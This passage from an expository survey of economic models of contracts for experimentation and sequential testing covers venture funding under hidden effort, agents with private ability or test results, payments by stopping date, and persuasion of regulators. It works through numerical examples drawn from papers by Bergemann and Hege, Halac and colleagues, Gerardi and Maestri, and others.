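| 4 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 86.7 | −30.9 |

A fifth period would add less than 0.4 to the project's value but 34 to the agent's required expected payoff, so the principal cannot afford it. She can fund four full periods, and the value left after the agent's payoff would cover about 8% of a fifth. A principal without competitors would want to fund only two, because that leaves her the most.

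In the four-period contract the agent receives 76.5 for a success in the first period, then 68, 59.5 and 51 for later ones. The 76.5 has three parts:

- The agent needs 21.25 to resist today's temptation, because a 40% chance of 21.25 is worth the 8.5 he could pocket.
- He needs another 25.5 because success ends the funding, and with it three further chances to pocket 8.5.
- The last 29.75 comes from what he would know after diverting the money. The principal would see a failure and lower her belief to 0.67, while he would still hold his at 0.8. She sets the later payments high enough to motivate someone who has become discouraged, and he could collect them without having become so.

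By the fourth period, the project has a one-in-six chance of success, and the principal keeps 49 if it succeeds. Her expected return of 8.2 is less than the 8.5 she invests, so she continues only because she promised to.

Bergemann and Hege find that the agent's share always falls towards the end, although strong discounting can make it rise at first. They note that founders' stakes shrink from one financing round to the next, but this is weak support because selling new shares dilutes founders whatever the reason for the sale. They also show that funding lasts longer when success is more valuable. This does not necessarily close the gap between the actual and efficient stopping dates, because the efficient date moves later too. If an abandoned project leaves assets to sell, the agent should get none of the proceeds, as they would reward him for failing. Bergemann and Hege see this as a reason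 for venture capitalists to hold convertible securities, which give them a fixed claim if the venture fails and a share if it succeeds.

Watching how the agent spends the money doesn't solve the problem if the principal cannot commit. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) compare investors who observe the use of funds with investors who don't, and find that funding stops too early in both cases. An investor who sees the agent divert a period's money has learned nothing bad about the project, so she still wants to fund it. The trade-off is between this commitment problem under close monitoring and the agent's information rent without it.

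### Slowing the money down

If future funding raises the payment needed to keep the agent honest, the principal can gain by making the future less valuable. Suppose she keeps whatever the agent's incentives do not require, and a long pause after the first failure halves the present value of everything that follows. In the four-period example, the agent then needs 48.9 for a success in the first period instead of 76.5. The principal gains about 10, although the pause reduces the project's total value by about 12.

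Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, study a principal who cannot commit to future funding, so a threat to pause it works only if she would still carry it out when the time came. They find that she may nevertheless delay funding deliberately. They also show that some equilibria in which behaviour depends on what has happened before are better for the principal, and may be better for the agent, than those in which it depends only on the current state of the project.

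The efficient equilibria begin with as much experimentation as possible and then switch to the worst continuation the two sides can sustain. The early periods are worth most because the belief is highest then, and the bad ending reduces what the agent gives up by succeeding early. A principal who can commit may also want to make the agent hurry. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), she concentrates incentives early, which the paper contrasts with standard models of long-term employment, where incentives are postponed.

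### When the agent knows his own ability

In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) give the agent a private type, his ability, which determines how often he succeeds on a feasible project. He also chooses each period whether to work, at a cost of $c$, and the principal cannot observe this choice. Since only the agent knows whether he worked, only he knows how much a failure reveals about the project. In a 2013 presentation, Halac and colleagues used the example of Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. The target might be impossible to meet, the firm knows more than Netflix about its own suitability, and Netflix cannot see how hard the firm works.

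The principal can commit to a contract, and the agent has money to pay her. If she knows his ability, she can sell him the project, as in the earlier problem of paying for information. With the numbers above, the agent pays 55.8 at the start and receives 100 for a success within five periods. He works for as long as is efficient, and she keeps the whole value. Bergemann and Hege's entrepreneur earned a rent in the same project because he could not pay such a fee.

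If the principal can see the agent's work but doesn't know his ability, she can reimburse him 8.5 for each period he works, up to the efficient stopping date for the ability he reports. Every agent then breaks even under every contract and has no reason to misreport. The search is therefore efficient when only the work or only the ability is hidden, but generally inefficient when both are.

#### Why the less able agent stops too soon

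Suppose a low-ability agent succeeds in 15% of the periods he works on a feasible project, and a high-ability agent in 20%. The prior stays at 0.8, the prize at 100 and the cost at 8.5. There is no discounting, and the principal thinks the two abilities are equally likely. It is efficient for the low-ability agent to work up to seven periods and for the high-ability agent to work up to eight.

A high-ability agent who takes the low-ability agent's contract can skip a quarter of the periods at random and still succeed as often as the low-ability agent. He saves the effort, so any contract that the low-ability agent will accept leaves him a profit. The principal can't forbid the skipping because she can't see the work, so she has to give him at least that profit under his own contract, as an information rent.

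If the low-ability agent's contract lasts seven periods, the high-ability agent's rent is at least 12.3. If it lasts three, the rent is 7.1. When the two types are equally likely, the principal prefers the shorter contract because it loses 3.4 of value if the agent has low ability but saves 5.2 of rent if he has high ability. She chooses three periods because the third adds 2.06 to the value of the search and 1.95 to the rent, while a fourth would add 1.49 to the value and 1.63 to the rent.

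The principal doesn't need to distort the high-ability agent's search, because a contract with a large reward for success and an equally large entry fee is too risky for the low-ability agent, who succeeds less often. Halac and colleagues prove that, in general, the high-ability agent works for the efficient length of time, and the low-ability agent works no longer than is efficient and typically less.

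This result also depends on learning. If everyone knew that the project was feasible, another period of the low-ability agent's work would always be worth the same. He would also be far more likely than the high-ability agent to reach a distant deadline without a success, so cutting his last periods would lose more value than it saved in rent. Halac and colleagues find that the principal would then either exclude him or let him work for the efficient length of time.

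#### Two menus that achieve the optimum

The principal can offer the best contracts as bonuses or as penalties, and lets the agent choose from the menu. In the example they are:

| | For low ability | For high ability |
|---|---|---|
| Periods allowed | 3 | 8 |
| Bonus menu: agent pays at the start | 0.95 | 17.55 |
| Bonus menu: agent receives on success | 76.27 | 100 |
| Penalty menu: agent receives at the start | 75.32 | 82.45 |
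| Penalty menu: agent pays if he never succeeds | 76.27 | 100 |
| Agent's expected profit | 0 | 7.13 |

The two menus give the agent the same total after every outcome. The low-ability agent's bonus of 76.27 is the smallest that keeps him working in the third period, when his chance of success is 11.1% and his expected bonus is therefore 8.5. A larger bonus with a larger fee would also keep him working, but it would make the low-ability contract more attractive to the high-ability agent, who wins the bonus more often.

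With a discount factor $\delta$ below 1 and a contract of $T$ periods, the low-ability bonuses are

$$b_T=\frac{c}{\beta_T\lambda_L},\qquad b_t=(1-\delta)\frac{c}{\beta_t\lambda_L}+\delta\,b_{t+1}.$$

These formulas apply when the efficient search is longer for the high-ability agent. For three periods and $\delta=0.9$, the bonuses are 75.5, 76.0 and 76.3, so the agent earns a larger bonus for a later success. The matching penalties for failure are 7.1, 7.3 and 76.3. The last is much larger because no later penalty remains to keep the agent working.

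In Bergemann and Hege's four-period contract, the entrepreneur's payment for a success is 51 plus 8.5 for each remaining period. The payment is lower for a later success because after each failure he receives another 8.5 that he could divert. Halac and colleagues' agent receives no money to divert, so the payment for a success does not include the 8.5 per remaining period.

The bonus menu resembles contract farming, where a company sells seed to a farmer and agrees to buy the crop at set prices. The penalty menu resembles a book advance that the author must repay if the manuscript never arrives. An agent would leave the penalty contract if he could, whereas the bonus contract makes staying worthwhile in every period.

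Halac and colleagues also cite a field experiment on tree planting in Zambia, in which farmers paid for seedlings and earned a reward if the trees survived a year. Of the farmers who paid a positive price, 35% had no trees a year later. Farmers could earn the reward only at the end of the year, so the experiment could not test whether rewards should rise with time.

#### How far the result extends

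Having more high-ability agents in the pool can lead to fewer successes. If their share in the example rises from 50% to 60%, the principal does best by excluding low-ability agents, and the overall success rate drops from 49% to 40%. Halac and colleagues suggest that this kind of effect could help explain why farmers in poor countries adopt so few new technologies.

Higher ability can also shorten the efficient search. In the same project, an agent who succeeds 12% of the time on a feasible project should work for up to four periods. The limit is eight periods at 20%, five at 50% and three at 80%. A very able agent learns so much from each failure that he soon has good reason to give up. If he took a less able agent's contract, he might quit before it ended, which makes his rent much harder to calculate. Halac and colleagues find the best menu of contracts for this case only without discounting,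 but they prove that the low-ability agent never works longer than is efficient, with or without discounting.

Limited liability gives both agents a rent and typically shortens both searches. The distortion can go the other way in *Learning from Failures* (2019), where the principal also chooses how much to produce and when to pay, and can reduce the agent's rent by having him experiment for longer than is efficient. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) adds limited liability and lets the agent privately discover something useful before he succeeds.

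Halac and colleagues assume nobody learns whether an abandoned project was feasible. In Gerardi and Maestri's model, the truth eventually emerges, and the principal pays the agent based on how his reports compare with it. Guo's model has no payments, so the principal can control only the agent's freedom to experiment.

### Why a success is not an approval

In these financing models, an infeasible project never succeeds, so a success proves that the project is feasible. The agent can waste the principal's money or give up too soon, but he cannot get a bad product accepted. He is also rewarded for success, which the principal wants as much as he does.

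The first example loses this protection if an infeasible project produces a false success in 5% of funded periods. After a success in the first period, the odds that the project is feasible are 40 to 1. If the first success comes in the fifth period, after four failures, the odds are only about 3 to 1, so about one in four such successes is false. A bonus that rises with time would therefore pay more for later successes even though they are less reliable.

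An agent who benefits from approval wants a success even without a bonus, and the principal's problem is to stop him from presenting a false one. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) notes that earlier work on contracts for experimentation largely concerns effort over time and the value of continued learning. In its model, the agent can launch harmful products, and giving him a share of the value does not deter him because limited liability shields him from the losses.

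## Paying when only the agent sees the results, 2012 onwards

An agent who alone sees the results can invent a success, withhold a real one or report a test he never ran. In the financing models he could do none of this, because both sides saw a success when it occurred. Scoring rules work with hidden results, but in the simplest models the agent investigates and reports only once. If he tests over several periods, he also chooses when to report, and his reports determine how long testing continues.

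Gerardi and Maestri (2012), in *A principal–agent model of sequential testing*, found the cheapest contract for an agent who alone sees the test results. In their example, a drug company hires scientists to look for a side effect. The company will sell the drug with or without a warning, so it will learn whether the drug has the side effect once patients take it.

### Tests that can prove only one state

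The state is either good or bad, where "good" means the state that a test can prove. In the drug example, this is the state in which the side effect exists. The agent can run one test per period at a cost of $c$. A test finds proof with probability $\alpha$, the quality of the test, if the state is good, and never finds it if the state is bad. As in the financing models, learning is success-or-nothing, so each test without proof multiplies the odds of the good state by $1-\alpha$.

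The principal sees neither the tests nor their results. Each period the agent reports "good" or "bad". Testing ends when he reports "good", or after $T$ reports of "bad". The principal then decides, the state becomes known, and she pays the agent. He has limited liability and no stake of his own in the decision.

The cheapest contract pays only for reports that turn out to be right. Let $w_t$ be the payment for a correct report of good in period $t$, and $w_B$ the payment for reporting bad throughout when the state is bad. The agent can combine skipped tests and false reports in a great many ways, but Gerardi and Maestri prove that the principal needs to remove only three temptations:

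- **Guessing.** The agent could report good in the first period without testing. If $p_1$ is the prior belief, this earns him $p_1w_1$ on average, so honest testing has to be worth at least that much.
- **Skipping a test.** He could save $c$, report bad, and test honestly from the next period on with his belief unchanged. In every period, testing now has to be worth at least as much as this.
- **Delaying a report.** Once he has proof, he could hold it back for a better payment later. With a discount factor of $\delta$, this requires $w_t\ge\delta w_{t+1}$.

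The other deviations are no better than these. An agent who plans to report good even if a test yields no proof may as well skip the test and save its cost. Guessing later is no better than guessing at once, because the discounted payments never rise over time. An agent who has skipped one test is more optimistic than the principal intended, so he is keener to run the next one and gains nothing by skipping it too.

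### The cheapest honest contract

Write $p_t$ for the belief at the start of period $t$ if no test has found proof. The optimal payments are

$$w_t=\frac{c}{\alpha p_t}+c\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\delta^{\,j-t}\left(\frac1{p_j}-1\right),\qquad
w_B=\frac{c}{\alpha(1-p_1)\delta^{T-1}}+c\sum_{j=0}^{T-2}\delta^{-j}.$$

Suppose a test costs 1, its quality is 0.5, the prior is 0.5, and the agent has three periods with no discounting. The probability he assigns to good before each test is then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. The formulas give a payment of 10 for a correct report of good in any period and 6 for a correct report of bad at the end.

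The payment has to be 10 for the last test because the chance of finding proof is then only 1/10, and a smaller payment would not cover the cost of 1. A payment of 4 would cover the cost in the first period, but an agent who found proof then would withhold it for two periods to collect 10.

| The agent's plan | Expected payment | Expected test costs | Left for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every period and report honestly | 7.375 | 2.375 | 5 |
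| Report good at once without testing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Skip one test, otherwise honest | 6.75 | 1.75 | 5 |
| Skip two tests, otherwise honest | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Never test and report bad throughout | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An agent who works honestly therefore earns an information rent of 5 on top of his expected test costs of 2.375. Gerardi and Maestri divide this rent by asking what he would earn if the results were public. The principal could then drop the payment for a bad report, because the agent could not pass off a guess as a result, but she would still have to pay 10 for proof to stop him from skipping tests. His rent would then be 2, all of it due to moral hazard. The other 3 is due to hidden information and comes from a payment of 6 that he collects half the time.

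Hidden results alone do not make the principal worse off. If she could count the tests, she would refund the agent's cost of 1 for each, and an agent with no stake in the decision would have no reason to skip a test or lie about its result.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the payments for correctly reporting good become 9.04, 9.60 and 10. They rise because the agent grows more pessimistic, but their discounted values fall, so he reports proof as soon as he has it. The payments follow the same rule as the bonuses that Halac and colleagues derived for a low-ability agent whose successes are public. When only the agent sees the results, the principal pays the same bonuses and adds the payment for a report of bad.

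Guessing is more attractive to the agent if he benefits from approval. Suppose the principal approves whenever he reports good, and approval is worth 2 to him whatever the truth. She can cut the payment for a correct report of good to 8, since approval gives him the other 2. But wrongly guessing good now earns him 2 instead of nothing, so she has to raise the payment for a correct report of bad from 6 to 8. Her expected payment rises only from 7.375 to 7.5, while his rent rises from 5 to 6.

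### Why testing stops too early

A fourth test would begin at a belief of 1/9, and the agent would run it only if the principal paid 18 for proof. She would then have to pay 18 for proof in the earlier periods too, or the agent would hold any early proof until the end. The higher payment also makes guessing more attractive, so she must also pay more for a bad report.

Suppose a wrong decision costs her 50. The table shows what each additional test brings and costs.

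| Test | Cut in expected loss | Added test cost | Added rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Second | 6.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Third | 3.13 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Fourth | 1.56 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Fifth | 0.78 | 0.53 | 8 |
| Sixth | 0.39 | 0.52 | 16 |

The principal would run five tests if she could do so herself, but she allows only three because she must also pay the agent's rent. Gerardi and Maestri show that the agency problem never lengthens the testing, because the rent always grows with the number of tests. They also find that she can't save money by setting a random deadline and keeping it secret, since the expected cost is the average of the costs of the possible deadlines.

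### Better tests can cost more

For a fixed number of tests, the agent's rent is U-shaped in the quality of the test. With three tests, a prior of 0.5 and a cost of 1, it is:

| Quality of the test | Hidden information | Moral hazard | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 14.0 | 16.3 |

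When tests are poor, an honest agent will probably pay for all three and find nothing, so guessing is tempting and the principal has to pay a lot for a bad report. When tests are good, each one that finds nothing makes the agent much more pessimistic, so the payment has to be very large to make the last test worth running. The agent can then skip an earlier test and still be optimistic when that payment is on offer.

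The steep right-hand side of the U depends on holding the number of tests at three. With tests of quality 0.8 and a loss of 50 from a wrong decision, the principal would buy only two tests, and the rent would be 3.75. That is less than the rent of 5 she pays for three tests of quality 0.5, so she gains from the better test once she can adjust the deadline.

### An agent who starts with a private belief

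Gerardi and Maestri also consider an agent who knows more than the principal at the start. The agent's initial belief that the state is good is either high or low, and the principal wants the same number of tests whichever belief the agent holds.

In the three-test example with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.4, the less optimistic agent needs 14 for a correct report of good, and the principal pays both types 14. This makes guessing more tempting for the optimistic agent, so the principal has to pay 6.5 for a correct report of bad. The optimistic agent's rent is 7, compared with 5 if the principal knew his belief. The less optimistic agent's rent is 6.3, compared with 5.6.

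Both types therefore profit from their private knowledge, whereas the low-ability agent in Halac and colleagues' contracts earned nothing from it. The optimal rents also don't depend on how common each type is.

A single contract is best as long as the low belief is above 1/3, the optimistic agent's belief after one test without proof. If the low belief is below 1/3, the principal does better with two contracts. The optimistic agent's contract pays more for early proof, which the other agent doesn't expect to find.

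### One report at the end, or many along the way

The contract in the worked example pays 10 and 6 whatever the date, so the principal could just as well ask for a single report after the last period. An agent who finds proof early would stop testing and wait. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, study when one final report is enough.

Their principal wants the agent to keep working for as long as possible, rather than to save money. She has a reward of fixed size, such as an endorsement that would make a forecaster's reputation, and she can award it with any probability from 0 to 1. In the example above, a principal who could pay at most 10 would get only three tests.

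The agent might be an analyst searching a company's accounts for a red flag. Each period of work has a cost and may turn up one piece of evidence, after which there is nothing more to learn. Unlike the proof in Gerardi and Maestri's model, the evidence may be inconclusive and may favour either answer. If evidence is more likely to turn up when the answer is yes, finding nothing gradually moves the agent's belief towards no.

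The difficulty is that different beliefs call for different rewards. An agent who is nearly sure of no will go on working only if a correct yes pays well. The same reward tempts an agent who leans towards yes to stop and say so. As the belief drifts from yes to no, it seems that the rewards should change with it. Li and Libgober prove that the principal gains nothing by changing them in three environments:

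- In a stationary environment, evidence arrives equally often whatever the answer is. Finding nothing leaves the belief where it was, so the same rewards suit every period.
- In a perfect-learning environment, any evidence that arrives settles the question.
- In a single-signal environment, only one kind of evidence exists. It may be inconclusive, but it always moves the belief in the same direction.

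Gerardi and Maestri's tests satisfy the last two conditions. With perfect learning, an agent who keeps working never says yes when the answer is no. He therefore collects the reward for a correct no whenever the answer is no, just as he would by giving up and saying no. Raising this reward can't make giving up more attractive relative to working, so the principal may as well keep it at its maximum throughout.

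This argument fails when the evidence is noisy. An agent who works may find misleading evidence for yes, say yes, and miss the reward for no. A higher reward for no is then worth more to an agent who gives up than to one who works.

Li and Libgober compute a ten-period example in which the prior probability of yes is 2/3. If the answer is yes, a period's work finds evidence for yes with probability 1/3 and for no with probability 1/10. If the answer is no, these probabilities are 1/10 and 1/5. After ten periods without evidence, the probability of yes falls to about 0.20.

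If the rewards can change over time, the agent will work for all ten periods at a cost of up to 0.049 per period, compared with 0.041 if he makes a single final report. The contract with changing rewards starts with a high reward for evidence of "no" and then lowers it. With a single final report, an agent who found such evidence in the eighth period would claim to have found it in the first to collect the higher reward.

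The gap arises when evidence is noisy in both directions, the belief drifts slowly and the horizon is long. It never arises with only two periods. Its value to the principal depends on her decision, because the extra work might never change that decision or might be the only work that could.

Even where one final report is enough, the best scoring rule can differ from those for a single investigation. Szalay's principal gained by removing the middle option, but in the single-signal environment Li and Libgober's principal may have to add one that pays something even for a wrong answer. This gives the agent a reason to start searching, because the option will suit him if he is still uncertain late in the search.

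Clinical results are noisy in both directions, which favours reporting along the way. But a trial produces hundreds of results, while the agent in Li and Libgober's model finds at most one piece of evidence, so their theorems don't cover clinical trials.

### When the truth stays hidden without proof

All these payments depend on the truth becoming known. Gerardi and Maestri mention an oil company that hires geologists to assess a site. If the geologists find nothing, the company doesn't drill, and nobody learns whether they were right.

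The principal then has to pay the same amount after every final report of bad. In the three-test example, the principal pays 6 for a report of bad and has to pay 16 for a correct report of good, which must still be worth 10 more than finding nothing. The agent's rent rises from 5 to 8.

The principal is much better off if she can check the proof herself. If the agent can hide proof but not forge it, he can't guess, so she pays 10 for proof and nothing otherwise. His rent drops from 8 to 2, even though the state of a rejected site still never becomes known.

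*Brave New Data* (Zou 2026) studies such evidence when the agent starts with a private belief. In the application, a firm pays an expert to check whether a task belongs in a dataset for evaluating AI. The agent searches once, choosing which of two states to look for and an effort $q$ between 0 and 1, which costs him $kq^2/2$. If that state is the true one, he finds a certificate of it with probability $q$. The principal loses 1 if she makes the wrong decision, and she considers every initial belief the agent could hold, from 0 to 1, equally likely.

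If the principal knew the agent's belief, she would have him look for a certificate of the less likely state, since only that would change her decision. But an agent who can earn the same reward for either certificate looks for the one that proves the more likely state.

Zou proves that an optimal contract pays only for certificates, whatever the agent says he believes. When search costs little, with $k$ below about 0.10, the principal offers equal rewards for the two certificates. The agent looks for evidence of the state he thinks more likely, and he searches hard enough that finding nothing is also informative. At $k=0.05$, the best reward is about 0.087. An agent who gives the likelier state a probability above roughly 0.57 then searches with full effort, so if he finds nothing, the other state must be true.

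When search is more expensive, the principal rewards only one certificate, even though the two states matter equally to her. When she switches from rewarding both certificates to rewarding one, the reward rises from 0.161 to 0.185, but the chance that she pays it falls from 73% to 45%, so her expected payment falls by almost a third. Agents who expect the unrewarded state now look for evidence against their own view.

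Once $k$ passes about 0.28, the principal cuts the reward sharply. Some agents who strongly expect the rewarded state still search and collect payments, but she would make the same decision whether or not they found anything.

In Gerardi and Maestri's model, the principal pays the agent 6 for finding nothing because she has to discourage guesses. Nobody can forge a certificate in Zou's model, so the principal pays the agent nothing when he reports nothing.

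### Bonuses that depend only on the date

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* is about the opposite danger, concealment. The principal can see a success, but the agent may first get a private sign that the project is promising. An agent who has seen the sign will work for a smaller bonus, but he won't report the sign if the principal responds by cutting his bonus.

Suppose a project is promising with prior probability 1/2. Each period of work costs the agent 1. If the project is promising, each period of work produces a success with probability 1/4 and reveals the sign with probability 1/2. Otherwise it produces neither. An agent who has seen the sign needs a success bonus of only 4 to keep working. An agent who has worked for one period and seen nothing believes the project is promising with probability 3/11, and so needs a bonus of about 14.7.

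The paper proves that the principal can do no better than post a single series of bonuses in advance and ask for no reports. If she wants two periods of work from an agent who sees nothing, the bonuses are 10.7, then 14.7, then 4 for as long as the project lasts. From the third period on, only an agent who has seen the sign keeps working. The first bonus is lower than the second because seeing the sign early is valuable to the agent, who can then work for the 14.7 with a much better chance of earning it.

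Kruse and Strack (2015), in *Optimal Stopping with Private Information*, ask what a principal who sees only when the agent stops can achieve by basing payment on that date. Until he stops, the agent privately watches a randomly changing number $X_t$, such as his current wage offer or the strength of the evidence. How $X_t$ moves next depends only on the date and its current value, and a higher value today makes higher values tomorrow more likely.

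Let $z(t,x)$ be the agent's average gain, apart from any payment, from stopping at date $t+1$ instead of $t$ when the number is $x$. The single-crossing condition is that $z$ falls as $x$ rises. A job-seeker satisfies this condition because he loses more by turning down a good offer than a poor one.

A cut-off rule tells the agent to stop the first time $X_t$ reaches a level $b(t)$, which may change with the date. Kruse and Strack prove that payments that depend only on the date can produce only cut-off rules, including every finite one. If waiting is worthwhile for the agent at some value of $X_t$, it is even more worthwhile at lower values, so these payments cannot make him stop at a low value and continue at a higher one.

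The payment that produces a given cut-off rule is

$$\pi(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=t}^{T-1}z(s,\tilde X_s)\;\middle|\;\tilde X_t=b(t)\right],\qquad \pi(T)=0.$$

Here $T$ is the last possible date. The process $\tilde X$ moves like $X$, except that whenever it would rise above the cut-off, it stays at the cut-off. The formula adds up the gains from waiting for an imaginary agent who starts exactly at the cut-off and continues to the last date.

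#### A small example

An entrepreneur runs a firm for up to three more months. Let $X$ be the number of bad signs minus the number of good ones. Each month, $X$ goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. Running the firm for another month is worth $3-X$ to him. His investor, who sees none of the signs, wants him to close it the first time $X$ reaches 1. Left alone, he would keep it open, because another month is still worth 2 to him.

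We can calculate the payments backwards from month 3, when the firm closes anyway and the payment is 0. The investor has to pay the agent 2 for closing in month 2, because that is what the agent gives up. In month 1, the agent gives up 2 immediately. The imaginary process then either falls to 0, where another month is worth 3, or would rise to 2 but stays at 1, where another month is worth 2. The average is 2.5, so the payment is 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. The same calculation gives 7.25 for closing in month 0.

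These payments work. If $X$ is 1 in month 1, closing pays 4.5. Carrying on is worth 2 now, plus either 3 later if $X$ falls or the payment of 2 for closing if it rises, so its total value also averages 4.5. He would carry on if $X$ were −1 and close if it were 2.

Using the real process instead of $\tilde X$ would give a payment of 4 for month 1, because a rise to 2 would make the next month worth only 1. This is too little, because an entrepreneur who sees things get worse can close the firm and take the payment. Everyone above the cut-off closes and receives the same payment as someone exactly at it. Since someone at the cut-off is indifferent between closing and carrying on, the formula can treat them all as if they were at the cut-off and carrying on. If $X$ starts at 0, it reaches 1 in month 1 half the time and otherwise stays below 1 until the end, so the investor expects to pay 2.25.

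#### What the formula covers

In continuous time the process reflects off the cut-off instead of pausing at it. Kruse and Strack (2017), in *An Inverse Optimal Stopping Problem for Diffusion Processes*, replace the sum with an integral:

$$\pi(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\int_t^T r(s,\tilde X_s)\,ds\;\middle|\;\tilde X_t=b(t)\right].$$

Here $r(s,x)$ is the rate at which the agent expects his payoff from stopping to change if he waits at date $s$ when the number is $x$. In one of their examples, a pharmaceutical firm decides when to bring a treatment to market. It ignores the benefit to patients beyond what they pay, so it invests too late. A government that can't see the firm's estimate of the treatment's value can correct this with a subsidy that depends only on the launch date.

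If the principal's gains from waiting also satisfy the single-crossing condition, she wants a cut-off rule too. Kruse and Strack show that she can get it with payments that depend only on when the agent stops, without asking the agent to report anything. An unemployment agency, for instance, wouldn't need to know which offers a worker had turned down. This holds when she treats the payments as mere transfers. If she wants to keep them low, paying by date alone isn't enough, but if the process is a random walk, she only has to let the agent choose from a menu at the start.

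When $X$ can reach any value from any other, only one payment schedule produces a given finite cut-off rule, up to a constant added to the payment at every date. Under limited liability, this constant must be large enough that no payment is negative. The principal must also know $z$, which means knowing what each further period is worth to the agent.

### Stopping and choosing a verdict

Wald's problem doesn't fit this framework because the value of another test doesn't fall steadily as the belief rises, but is highest between his two thresholds. *Mechanism Design for Stopping Problems with Two Actions* (Wu, 2018) extends the result to an agent who stops and then picks one of two actions, with payments that depend on the date and the action.

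Wu's rules have two thresholds at each date. The agent takes one action if the state is below the lower threshold and the other if it is above the upper one. Payments can produce every rule of this kind if and only if, for each action, an agent committed to that action would never find waiting another period more attractive as the state moves further in that action's favour.

A statistician testing a hypothesis meets this condition if the payoffs for right and wrong verdicts are constant over time. His belief doesn't change on average, so if he has already settled on a verdict, waiting lowers his expected payoff by the cost of a test, whatever his belief is. The principal can therefore make him use any pair of thresholds she likes.

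For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, and can run one more test that costs 0.01 and is right two times in three. Following the test gives him 0.667 − 0.01 = 0.657, so he tests if his belief that the product is good is between 0.343 and 0.657. If the principal wants him to reject immediately at 0.4 or below, she pays him 0.057 for rejecting without the test. At 0.4, rejecting immediately is then worth 0.6 + 0.057 = 0.657, the same as testing, and his threshold for approving stays at 0.657.

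This works because the statistician already cares about being right. If an agent gains 0.3 from every approval, right or wrong, his beliefs don't affect how much he values each verdict. Payments based on the date and verdict shift his preference between verdicts equally after good and bad results. Unless the principal makes him exactly indifferent, he picks the date and verdict that pay best and has no reason to run a test. To make the results matter to him, she has to base his reward on the truth or on evidence she can check.

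## Approval as the agent's reward: who controls the decision, 2007 to 2019

A regulator such as the FDA pays the agent nothing, so approval is his only reward. If the results are public, the principal can still influence his testing through the evidence she demands. Her influence depends on whether she can ask for more tests and whether she can commit to a standard.

### Stopping at even odds

Brocas and Carrillo's *A Theory of Influence* (2005), published in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*, studies an agent who can run public tests for free and decides when to stop. One example is a committee chair who can prolong a discussion or call a vote. The chair has no private information, and his power comes from being able to call the vote when the evidence happens to favour him.

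Suppose the belief is now $p$, and the agent will stop when it reaches either a higher level $H$ or a lower level $L$. Since the belief doesn't move on average, the probability of reaching $H$ first is

$$\frac{p-L}{H-L}.$$

The accuracy of the tests doesn't appear in this formula. More accurate tests bring the belief to one of the two levels sooner, but they don't change the probability of reaching each level first, provided the belief moves in steps small enough not to overshoot.

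In the running example, the principal's myopic threshold is 1/2. If tests are free, the agent never quits, so $L$ is effectively 0 and he wins approval with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. The principal eventually approves every good product and half of the bad ones. As before, half of the products she approves are bad and she gains nothing on average, although testing until the truth was clear would have given her 0.333.

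*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how an agent can choose an investigation that maximizes the chance of approval. In its example, a judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. He then wins 60% of cases, the most any investigation could achieve, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and knows how the investigation works.

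They plot the agent's payoff against the principal's belief and imagine a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. The string's height at the prior is the most the agent can expect, and the points where it touches the graph are the final beliefs he should aim for. If approval is worth 1, the graph is at 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and at 1 from there on. The string rises from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, so with a prior of 1/3 the agent can expect at most 2/3. Because he aims for final beliefs of 0 and 1/2, the principal is certain when she rejects but indifferent when she approves. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend the method to investigations whose cost is proportional to the uncertainty they are expected to remove.

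Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the agent commits to an investigation in advance, as a company does when it registers a drug trial, and reports whatever it finds. Henry and Ottaviani show that an agent who tests step by step doesn't need this commitment. He gets approval at even odds, and at any lower belief another free test can only help him, so he never wants to depart from the plan. As the cost of testing and the discount rate go to zero, his payoff approaches the one Kamenica and Gentzkow calculate.

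The agent profits because the principal's decision is all or nothing. If she could license the product for a share of patients equal to her belief, the share would average 1/3 however he tested. A middle option can change when he stops. Suppose she grants a restricted licence when her belief is at least 0.3 and a full one when it is at least 0.6. If bad results bring her belief down to 0.3, he can accept the restricted licence or keep testing in the hope of reaching 0.6, which happens half the time. Under Brocas and Carrillo's rule, he keeps testing only if the restricted licence is worth less than half as much to him as the full one.

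A principal who can investigate for herself is harder to exploit. Suppose she can learn the truth in the running example for 0.12. At a belief of 4/5, checking would avert an expected loss of 0.2, so she would check before approving. At 8/9, it would avert only 0.11, so she would approve without checking. The agent therefore tests until he has four net successes. His chance of approval falls from 2/3 to 3/8, and her gain rises from nothing to 0.29, although she never checks. Competition between sources of information has a similar effect, according to a USC news release on the 2007 article.

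### How each side responds to the other's threshold

Henry and Ottaviani make the agent pay for his tests and compare outcomes under different rules. The belief about the product changes continuously as public results arrive. Testing costs the agent $c$ per unit of time, approval is worth $v$ to him whether the product is good or bad, and both sides discount the future at rate $r$. Approval gives the principal a gain $g$ if the product is good and a loss $b$ if it is bad.

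Let $S$ be the approval threshold and $s$ the agent's quitting threshold. Write $\Psi$ for the present value of receiving 1 if and when the belief reaches $S$ before $s$, and $\psi$ for the present value of receiving 1 if and when it reaches $s$ first. The payoffs are

$$u_{\text{agent}}=\Psi v-(1-\psi-\Psi)\frac{c}{r},\qquad
u_{\text{principal}}=\Psi\,[Sg-(1-S)b].$$

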